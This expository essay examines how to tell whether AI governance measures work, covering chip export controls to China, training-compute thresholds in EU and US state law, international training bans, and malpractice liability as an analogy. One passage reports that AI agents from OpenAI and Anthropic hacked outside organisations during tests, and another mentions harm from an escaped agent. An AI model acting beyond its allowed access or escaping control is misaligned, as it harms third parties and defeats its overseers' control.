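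When export controls deter a sale, the success is hard to observe, since a distributor that turns down a suspicious order for fear of prosecution leaves no record. Whether the controls deny China chips is easier to observe, because a researcher can in principle count the chips there without knowing sellers' motives.

Success rates from research on economic sanctions do not help in judging the chip controls. Morgan and colleagues left out restrictions that came with no demand, and the chip controls include no offer to resume supply if China changes a policy. China therefore has no demand to meet, and the controls succeed to the extent that it ends up with less computing power (compute) than it would have had without them.

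Lack of interest in the Chinese market is a poor explanation for compliance by Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 at roughly one million, most of them versions that Nvidia had weakened to stay within the limits. A company that redesigns a product to comply with a rule presumably wanted to sell the original. The redesign is better evidence of restraint than most enforcement records, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia feared punishment or obeys the law as a general policy, as a large company might. It is also a poor guide to the behavior of small intermediaries, which may have less to lose.

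The threat is weaker after the first sale. Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are liable for a later resale only if they know that the reseller intends to break the rules, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. If they see warning signs, they must ask questions and must not deliberately avoid learning the answers. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

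### Prosecutions and seizures

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions. In March 2026, in the largest case, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over about $2.5 billion of equipment.

The number of cases is almost useless as a measure of smuggling, because one case may involve a few chips and another tens of thousands. It also lags behind events, as when the Super Micro indictment became public long after BIS had put a hold on shipments to the customer involved. A rise in prosecutions could mean that smuggling has increased, or just that investigators have uncovered older shipments.

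The number of prosecutions understates the number of violations because it leaves out undiscovered schemes. As with tax audits, adding investigators may uncover more cases even while violations fall.

Seizures are even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* recounts a case in Taiwan, where the authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, of which 74 reached China. If the accusation is true, deterrence failed for all 130 servers, because the threat of prosecution did not stop the attempt, while denial failed only for the 74 that reached China. A rising total of intercepted chips could therefore mean that denial is working better while deterrence is working worse.

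### Estimates of diverted chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak operations per second. The median would be about a third of China's compute.

The estimate combines two approaches. One starts from alleged diversions outside China and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

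Almost 90% of the alleged diversions in the first approach come from two cases. The shares below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| Alleged diversions, 2024–2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% |
| All other cases | 30,000 | 11% |
| Total | 282,000 | 100% |

Both large cases are uncertain. The Super Micro figure covers all $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Chinese customers, denies smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia looked for Megaspeed's 136,000 chips in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them at other warehouses. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total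 falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI's final estimate would fall by a smaller proportion because it already allowed for doubt in both cases.

The detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that 25% of diverted compute has been detected, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The same known cases imply eight times as much diverted compute at a 10% detection rate as at 80%. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The rate may be higher for chips, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

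Other estimates are of a similar size, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its own estimate of grey-market sales. If CNAS's assumptions about sellers were wrong, all three estimates would share the error.

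Customs data provide a check that does not depend on catching smugglers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But this comparison covers only one route, and two countries' records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods that pass through a third country.

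The research firm SemiAnalysis has published a much higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. The conversion assumes the figure counts only the chips' rated power. If the figure also includes the rest of the server or the cooling, it represents fewer chips.

Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would leave out the sales that sellers refused.

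### Grey-market prices

Restricted chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the list price, according to Epoch AI. If anyone could supply them without risk or special effort, competition should remove most of that premium. At those prices, a fixed budget buys half to two thirds as many chips as it would at list price, so the controls can reduce China's compute even when smuggling succeeds.

A change in the premium is harder to interpret, because enforcement is only one influence on it.

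| Change | Grey-market price | Chips smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement becomes stricter | Rises | Fall |
| Chinese demand grows | Rises | Rise |
| Smuggling becomes easier | Falls | Rise |
| Chinese-made chips improve | Falls | Fall |

To tell the first two apart, a researcher needs to know whether smuggling rose or fell, which is uncertain. Reported prices also come from the few deals that journalists and prosecutors have described. In one, chips with a list price of about $50 million sold for $103 million, while in another, $180 million of chips sold for $230 million. During a worldwide shortage, chips may also sell above list price where they are legal, so the premium can overstate the effect of the controls.

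### Licensed sales: a low number with other causes

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and a similar chip from AMD.

Very few of these chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the released entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped." Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia had delivered none by May, and that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That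 is roughly 5% of the number approved, which also includes AMD's chips.

Deterrence cannot explain this low number, because a licensed sale breaks no rule. US and Chinese policies both contribute to it. The US government takes 25% of the proceeds, and Nvidia said its licences were subject to "strict conditions and limited volumes" in a statement carried by The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Beijing discourages companies from buying American chips because it wants them to use domestic ones, though it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

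American restrictions stopped legal sales of the H20 chip in April 2025. The United States lifted the restrictions in July, but China then restricted imports, and sales did not resume. The sales figures alone would show one long interruption, even though its cause changed from American policy to Chinese policy.

H200 sales did not jump after the rule changed. A jump would have revealed suppressed demand, but its absence is weak evidence that the earlier ban had no effect, because Chinese policy had also changed and the United States had attached new conditions. The 3.4 million chips requested in the applications are also an unreliable measure of demand, because companies that expect BIS to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more than they need.

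### One record with two readings

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, concludes in *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips continue to reach China. According to Tom's Hardware, it tracked 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and some of the buyers have ties to China's defence and intelligence sectors.

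A critic can call this a failure because, more than two years after the first controls, institutions with military connections could still obtain the chips that the United States most wanted to keep from them. A supporter can reply that 56 chips is a tiny number and that, without the controls, these institutions could have ordered thousands from an authorised dealer.

Both readings depend on how many chips the institutions would have bought without the controls. If they needed only 56, the controls only made them pay more. If they wanted 5,000, the controls stopped nearly 99% of the purchases, unless the institutions got the rest some other way. The record shows that some buyers still wanted Nvidia chips even though Beijing encouraged them to buy Chinese ones, which counts against the idea that nobody was tempted. But it includes only purchases that left documents. If the number fell to zero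 next year, the institutions might have given up, switched to Chinese chips or stopped publishing their contracts.

BIS licensed the sale of 272,000 chips to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered those chips, the sales would have been legal and would not have appeared in a record of violations.

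### China's total compute

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8% to 9% of the world total, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. These numbers are approximate calculations from the shares Epoch reports. All the uncertainty about smuggling carries over to the estimate for China, which also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

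Leaving out rented chips understates how much compute Chinese companies can use. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and remotely accessed ones together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Counting in H100-equivalents can overstate it, because the unit measures only peak operations per second. It ignores differences in memory and software that may make a Chinese chip less useful than its rating suggests.

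China's share of world compute can also fall while its total rises. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if the computing power sold to China doubled in a year, its share of the total sold would fall by a fifth. Supporters of the controls could accurately cite the smaller share, and critics the larger total.

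### The gap between Chinese and American models

A model's quality depends on training methods, data and staff as well as chips. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, an AFP report from December 2026, says strong models from China's Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have increased the pressure on American rivals. An analyst it quotes says Chinese developers still train on advanced Nvidia chips. Their progress therefore does not show that Chinese-made chips are good enough, or that more compute would not have helped.

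A simple model shows how algorithmic progress can hide the effect of denial. Suppose a model's quality depends on the computing power behind it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The leading country has R times as much compute as the follower. Compute in both countries grows by a factor g each year, efficiency improves by a factor a, and both use the same methods. The follower then reaches any given level of quality later than the leader by

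t = ln R / ln(ga) years.

The table assumes that the leader would have four times as much compute without export controls and has ten times as much with them. Both numbers are invented. The growth factor g is 2.5, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chip sales.

| | Lag without controls | Lag with controls | Added by the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods do not improve (a = 1) | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
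| Methods become three times as efficient each year (a = 3) | 8 months | 14 months | 5–6 months |

In both rows, the controls reduce the follower's compute by 60%, but this adds less than half as much delay when methods improve quickly. An observer who saw a 14-month lag might credit all of it to the controls, although eight months of it would have existed without them. Another might decide that the controls had failed because the lag was so short.

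Actual gaps also have other causes. Washington accuses Chinese laboratories of training models to imitate American ones, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, a copy of another AFP report. Imitation would narrow the gap without more chips. Scarcity might also push Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Comparing each country's best model leaves out how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, and a chip shortage may limit these first.

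### The case that the controls work

The Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that controls on chipmaking equipment have kept China from replacing the chips it cannot buy. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has been unable to move beyond an older manufacturing process. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Even if it produced 800,000 of them in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, their total computing power would equal only 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's in those years. The Council considers these production estimates very generous.

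This argument assumes that without the controls, SMIC would have better equipment and Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's best chips in large numbers. The second assumption is easier to support, because Chinese customers pay high premiums for smuggled chips and have rented chips abroad. They would have much less reason to do either if they could get what they needed at home.

The comparison with Nvidia is less useful for measuring the controls' effect. Huawei would probably trail Nvidia even without the controls, and it might sell even fewer chips if Nvidia's best were freely available in China. The 5% figure mainly shows how little China can replace from domestic production. This limited capacity makes a cut in foreign supply more damaging, but the figure does not measure how large the cut has been.

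The two sets of controls also support each other. Restricting chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and restricting equipment limits how much Huawei can supply. The effect of the chip controls therefore depends on how well the equipment controls work, which an evaluation of the chip controls alone could miss.

### The case that the controls fail or backfire

Smuggled and rented chips already weaken the controls, and critics say the controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that Chinese companies held 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia held 55%, down from about 95% in 2022. Huawei has said that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang long argued that the restrictions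 were helping Chinese competitors.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese output than the Council. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies, the central processing pieces of AI chips, each year if it devoted all its relevant capacity to Huawei's AI chips. That is an upper limit, since SMIC has other customers and a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is also subject to US export controls.

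The controls would have backfired only if Chinese companies ended up with more compute than they would have had by continuing to buy from Nvidia. Market shares can't show that. Suppose Chinese buyers used to get 100 chips a year, five of them from Chinese makers, and now get 60, of which 41% are from Chinese makers. Those makers would sell about 25 chips a year instead of five, but buyers would get 40 fewer overall.

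The argument is stronger over a longer period. A country might lose compute for several years and then gain an industry that no foreign government can cut off. Whether the controls would be to blame depends on what Beijing would have done without them. It kept discouraging purchases of American chips after the United States relaxed its rules, which suggests that it wanted domestic production anyway. But by then it had also learned that Washington could cut off supply, and it would remember this even after a restriction was lifted.

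### How stockpiling distorts the timing

Buyers who expect a restriction have a reason to buy early. Chinese AI companies tried to secure capacity at overseas data centres before the November 2026 rule, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). They bought almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the US restriction in April 2025, though it is unclear how much of this was stockpiling.

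An invented example shows the effect on a comparison of sales before and after a rule.

| | Year before | Year after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought if there were no rule | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Chips bought when buyers expect the rule | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Sales fall by 75% when the rule takes effect, yet over the two years buyers get as many chips as they would have without it. The rule reduces their supply only once the stockpile runs out. In the first year, a study of sales would therefore overstate how much the rule had reduced buyers' supply. A study of AI models would find no effect yet, and could wrongly conclude that there would never be one.

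### Checking where chips are

Huang said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed it was happening. A lack of evidence means little if sellers and governments cannot check where chips go. Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways to track them.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive |
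| Inspecting data centres by video | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Inspecting data centres in person | High | Invasive |
| Asking buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Measuring how quickly a chip responds to servers in known places | High | Not invasive |

The last method works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, and timing its answers to several servers can narrow down its location. The method is of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they are not yet switched on.

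Avellar and Grunewald propose these methods mainly to catch violations, and expect private companies to do much of the work because BIS has limited staff and outdated technology. Random checks could also let researchers estimate diversion without starting from known cases and borrowing a detection rate from tax evasion, as they do now. Suppose inspectors picked 1,000 exported chips at random and could not locate 30. Researchers could estimate that about 3% of all exported chips were missing, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. Some of those chips might be lost or in another country, and officials would have to ensure that buyers could not fake the results.

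Existing checks cannot provide such an estimate. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, but presumably it chose those it found suspicious, much as tax officials choose returns for ordinary audits. Nvidia has built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Customers with nothing to hide are the most likely to turn it on, so a clean record among them would be an example of screening. The proposed Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for advanced AI chips. Nvidia has opposed such a requirement, but after the Megaspeed affair Congress was considering adding the act to its annual defence bill.

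## Training-compute thresholds: restraint or coincidence?

Training-compute thresholds in law impose duties on developers that already have chips, whereas export controls keep chips from some developers. A company that trains a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP) must take steps such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. Larger models are still allowed, so a developer breaks the law only if it crosses the threshold and neglects these duties. It can also legally avoid the duties by keeping its model below the threshold, which leaves no enforcement record.

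### The laws in Europe, California and New York

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue condition | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Over $500 million a year for the main duties |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
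| Duties begin | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% penalty is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

In the European Union, a model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk", although its developer can contest this by showing that its capabilities do not justify the label, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. The notice must include a compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations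 for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but developers can estimate it fairly easily.

### Four months of enforcement in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

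Mondaq calls the AI Office's requests for information legally binding. But Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the first ones were titled "Simple request for information", and for some AI systems the Act lets companies leave a simple request unanswered. All the companies asked about safety replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

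In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, then said that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible, which suggests that the Commission had not yet opened a formal one. Coverage up to early December describes requests and questions but no fines.

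The absence of fines is evidence that the law works only if a failing law would have led to fines by now. If a case takes at least a year from the first request to a penalty, the Commission would have fined nobody by December 2026 even if no developer had complied. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so some of the 30 companies without training summaries may not be late.

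It is also unclear whether the hacking incidents were violations. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover testing. The Commission also does not know how many incidents there were. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

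The duties applied for a year before fines began in August 2026, which allows a better test. If developers published more and reported incidents faster after that date, the threat of fines would be a plausible cause, though not the only one, because developers knew the date in advance and the hacking incidents drew attention to safety that same summer.

### Looking for models just below the line

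Bunching analysis could reveal whether developers keep training compute below the threshold to avoid the duties. Economists use the method to study taxpayers whose reported incomes cluster just below the level at which a higher tax rate begins. A researcher would sort models into bands by training compute and use the bands away from the threshold to estimate how many models would fall just below it if it had no effect. If more models than expected fell just below the threshold and fewer just above, that would suggest some developers had limited compute to stay under it.

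Suppose the researcher expects 10 models in the band below the threshold and finds 16. If each model's size is independent of the others, the number in the band follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k models is

P(k) = 10ᵏe⁻¹⁰ / k!.

The probabilities for 16 and above add up to about 5%, so chance alone would produce an excess at least this large about once in 20 tries. The same 60% excess would be much stronger evidence against chance if there were more models.

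| Models expected | Models found | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 13% |
| 10 | 16 | 5% |
| 100 | 160 | Less than one in a million |

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified only slightly more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and several came from the same few companies, so their sizes were not independent. The expected number is also an estimate. If it should have been 12 instead of 10, the probability of finding 16 or more rises to 16%.

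A test this small can also miss real restraint. If the law led three developers to stay below the threshold, raising the expected number from 10 to 13, the researcher would find 16 or more only about a quarter of the time.

The companies with the largest models are unlikely to bunch just below a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a company goes from the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁶ in about 20 months. A company that stopped at the EU threshold would soon be far behind its competitors, so any bunching there should come mainly from smaller developers.

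### How uncertain compute estimates hide bunching

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips achieve 35% of their peak speed, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. At 45%, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates, but not the share of peak speed achieved, can't tell whether the model is above the threshold.

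Errors like this spread a real cluster across neighbouring bands. Suppose six developers each deliberately stop training a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each outside estimate of that compute has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true figure. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about 37% of the estimates would fall between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The six models would add about two to the count in that band, and an increase from 10 to 12, for example, would not stand out.

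Notifications to the Commission should contain better figures, but they cover only models that cross the threshold or are about to. They leave out the models that stay below it, which a bunching study needs most. The Commission could fill this gap through its AI Office, which can request the documentation that providers of general-purpose models below 10²⁵ FLOP must also keep.

### When compute changes for other reasons

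OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU duties began. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. Someone comparing only the dates and the compute might credit the law for the reduction.

Epoch AI attributed the drop in training compute to OpenAI's finding that it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning than by building another very large one. The drop brought no obvious legal benefit in Europe, because both models were probably above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again, which would be odd if the threshold had been holding the company back.

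A rise in compute after a threshold is lifted can likewise be mistaken for evidence that the threshold had restrained developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Because training runs were growing, more models would have crossed that threshold afterwards even if the order had restrained nobody. The order also required only reports, so developers had little reason to stay below the threshold.

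These rival explanations can be tested against each other. If developers are responding to the law, models should cluster below the legal thresholds rather than below arbitrary figures such as 3 × 10²⁵, and only after developers learn where the thresholds will be. A technical change could reduce compute at any time, and there is no reason to expect it to leave models just below a legal threshold.

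### Leaving the market or changing the count

A developer can also train a large model and keep it out of the EU. Suppose ten developers each train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Seven release theirs in the EU and comply, while three release theirs only outside the EU. Compliance in the EU is 100%, but all ten models exist. Withholding the three protects Europeans from some misuse, but not from harm that crosses borders, such as an attack by an escaped agent.

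Developers sometimes withhold models for reasons other than a compute threshold. In 2024, Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection law.

Other developers may change how they count compute. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to build the capacity to verify those figures. In the 10,000-chip example, a developer could bring its model below the threshold by assuming 35% efficiency instead of 45%. Reported figures would then bunch below the threshold even though the training had not changed. Comparing them with cloud companies' billing records, which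 already include chip-hours, could expose the difference.

The rules for modified models create another threshold that companies can stay below. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a company could generally use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, twice the amount that triggers the systemic-risk duties for a new model.

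Even deliberate limits on training compute may do little to reduce danger. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that compute is a poor measure of whether a system can serve as a weapon, and point out that Ukraine's military uses small, specialised models on modest hardware. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient in a year, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP will match one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP the year before.

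### International limits on training

Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would ban certain training altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored ones, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as dangerous training needs less compute.

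Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 5,000 of these chips, running at 40% of peak speed, could still perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months.

What a verification body can infer from finding nothing depends on how likely it was to find a violation. If p is the probability it gave to a secret project before searching, and d is the chance that the search would have found one, the probability that a project exists after an empty search is

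p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The table assumes that p is 20%.

| Chance that the search finds a project | Probability of a project after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% |

A thorough search for large data centres would therefore provide much less reassurance about research on a few chips than about large data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an amount he considers effectively undetectable.

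Even if nobody had broken the agreement, the reason might be denial or screening rather than deterrence. The strictest proposals allow for denial because they put all advanced chips in monitored buildings where inspectors can cut the power. There may also have been screening, with some governments signing because they had no plans for such training.

An unused verification power is just as ambiguous. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and Scher notes that none has ever done so. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating. Alternatively, governments may have seen nothing suspicious enough to justify an inspection, or wanted to avoid the political consequences of an accusation. If potential violators believe that nobody will demand an inspection, the power deters very little.

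The recent proposals also give little detail on how governments would respond to detected violations. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude penalties from their analysis. Scher says that the draft agreement he uses does not specify enforcement in detail, though he suggests that penalties could include prison. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible.

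Suppose a violation is worth G to a government, the response would cost it P, and other governments would respond to a detected violation with probability s. The threat deters the violation if

G < dsP.

With P = 100 and s = 0.1, raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% increases the largest gain the threat can deter from 5 to 9. Keeping detection at 50% and raising s to 0.9 increases it from 5 to 45.

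## Medical malpractice: what lawsuits reveal about the deterrent effect of liability

People harmed by an AI system may also be able to sue its developer, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Such lawsuits are recent. Researchers know much more about whether the threat of damages makes people careful in medicine, because they have studied malpractice for decades.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists four things a patient must prove to win a malpractice suit in the United States: the doctor had a duty to treat them, the treatment fell below professional standards, this lapse injured them, and the law can compensate the injury. Damages compensate that patient, and they also deter malpractice if other doctors take more care because a patient might sue them.

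### Why liability should make people careful

A party that must pay for harm has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a precaution costs B per patient and lowers the probability of an injury from p₀ to p₁, and an injury costs the patient L. The precaution is worthwhile if

B < (p₀ − p₁)L.

The American judge Learned Hand used a similar comparison in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a barge had been negligent.

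Suppose a second check of drug doses costs a hospital $20 per patient and halves the chance of a $100,000 injury, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The check prevents $50 of expected harm per patient. If the hospital has to pay for every injury its negligence causes, skipping the check saves it $20 per patient but adds $50 in expected damages.

The incentive shrinks if many injured patients receive nothing. A hospital that pays for only a share c of the harm saves money by taking the precaution only if

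B < c(p₀ − p₁)L.

With c at 10%, skipping the check costs the hospital $5 in damages, so the check no longer pays for itself. The hospital may still do it out of conscience or concern for its reputation. If it does the check because of liability, the patients who avoid injury have nothing to sue over, so court records don't show that liability worked.

### From injury to claim to trial

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how often negligent injuries lead to malpractice claims. Its researchers reviewed more than 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. As in a random tax audit, they sampled from all patients, not just those who had complained. They found 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated that about 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim.

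Nearly all the negligent injuries the reviewers found led to no claim, and most claims came from patients in whose records they found no negligent injury. Comparing totals would have overstated how often negligence led to a claim. The researchers estimated that New York had one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, which would suggest a rate of about 13%. The reviewers could be wrong, since a hospital record may omit a mistake and doctors can disagree about what counts as negligent.

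Settlements further distort the evidence from trials. In a later study of malpractice claims, David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts read the files of both settled and tried cases. Klerman and Lee (2025) report in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. If half of all claims involved an error, only 30% of the tried ones would. A researcher who read only trial verdicts would overestimate how often patients sue without good reason.

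If the 1.5% and 10% rates applied to the same patients, 1,000 negligent injuries would lead to about 15 claims and one or two trials. Doctors still have reason to worry about lawsuits, because each treats so many patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a survey in which 31% of physicians had been sued for malpractice during their careers, but more than 70% of the suits ended without a payment to the patient.

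### Why close cases go to trial

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, offered a general explanation of which disputes end in a trial. Both sides save money by settling, so they go to court only if they disagree enough about who will win. In their model, that happens when

P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J,

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, J is the damages at stake, and C and S are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement. If a trial would cost $200,000 more than settling and the damages are $1 million, the estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

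Every case can be placed on a scale of how careless the defendant was, with the legal standard as a point on that scale. Each side judges the case's position with some error. Suppose the plaintiff places the case at the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff then sees a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. Their estimates differ by 34 points, so they go to trial. If both judgments were two standard deviations lower, the estimates would be about 2% and 0.1%. The two sides would disagree just as much about how careless the defendant was, but they would nearly agree about the result, so they would settle.

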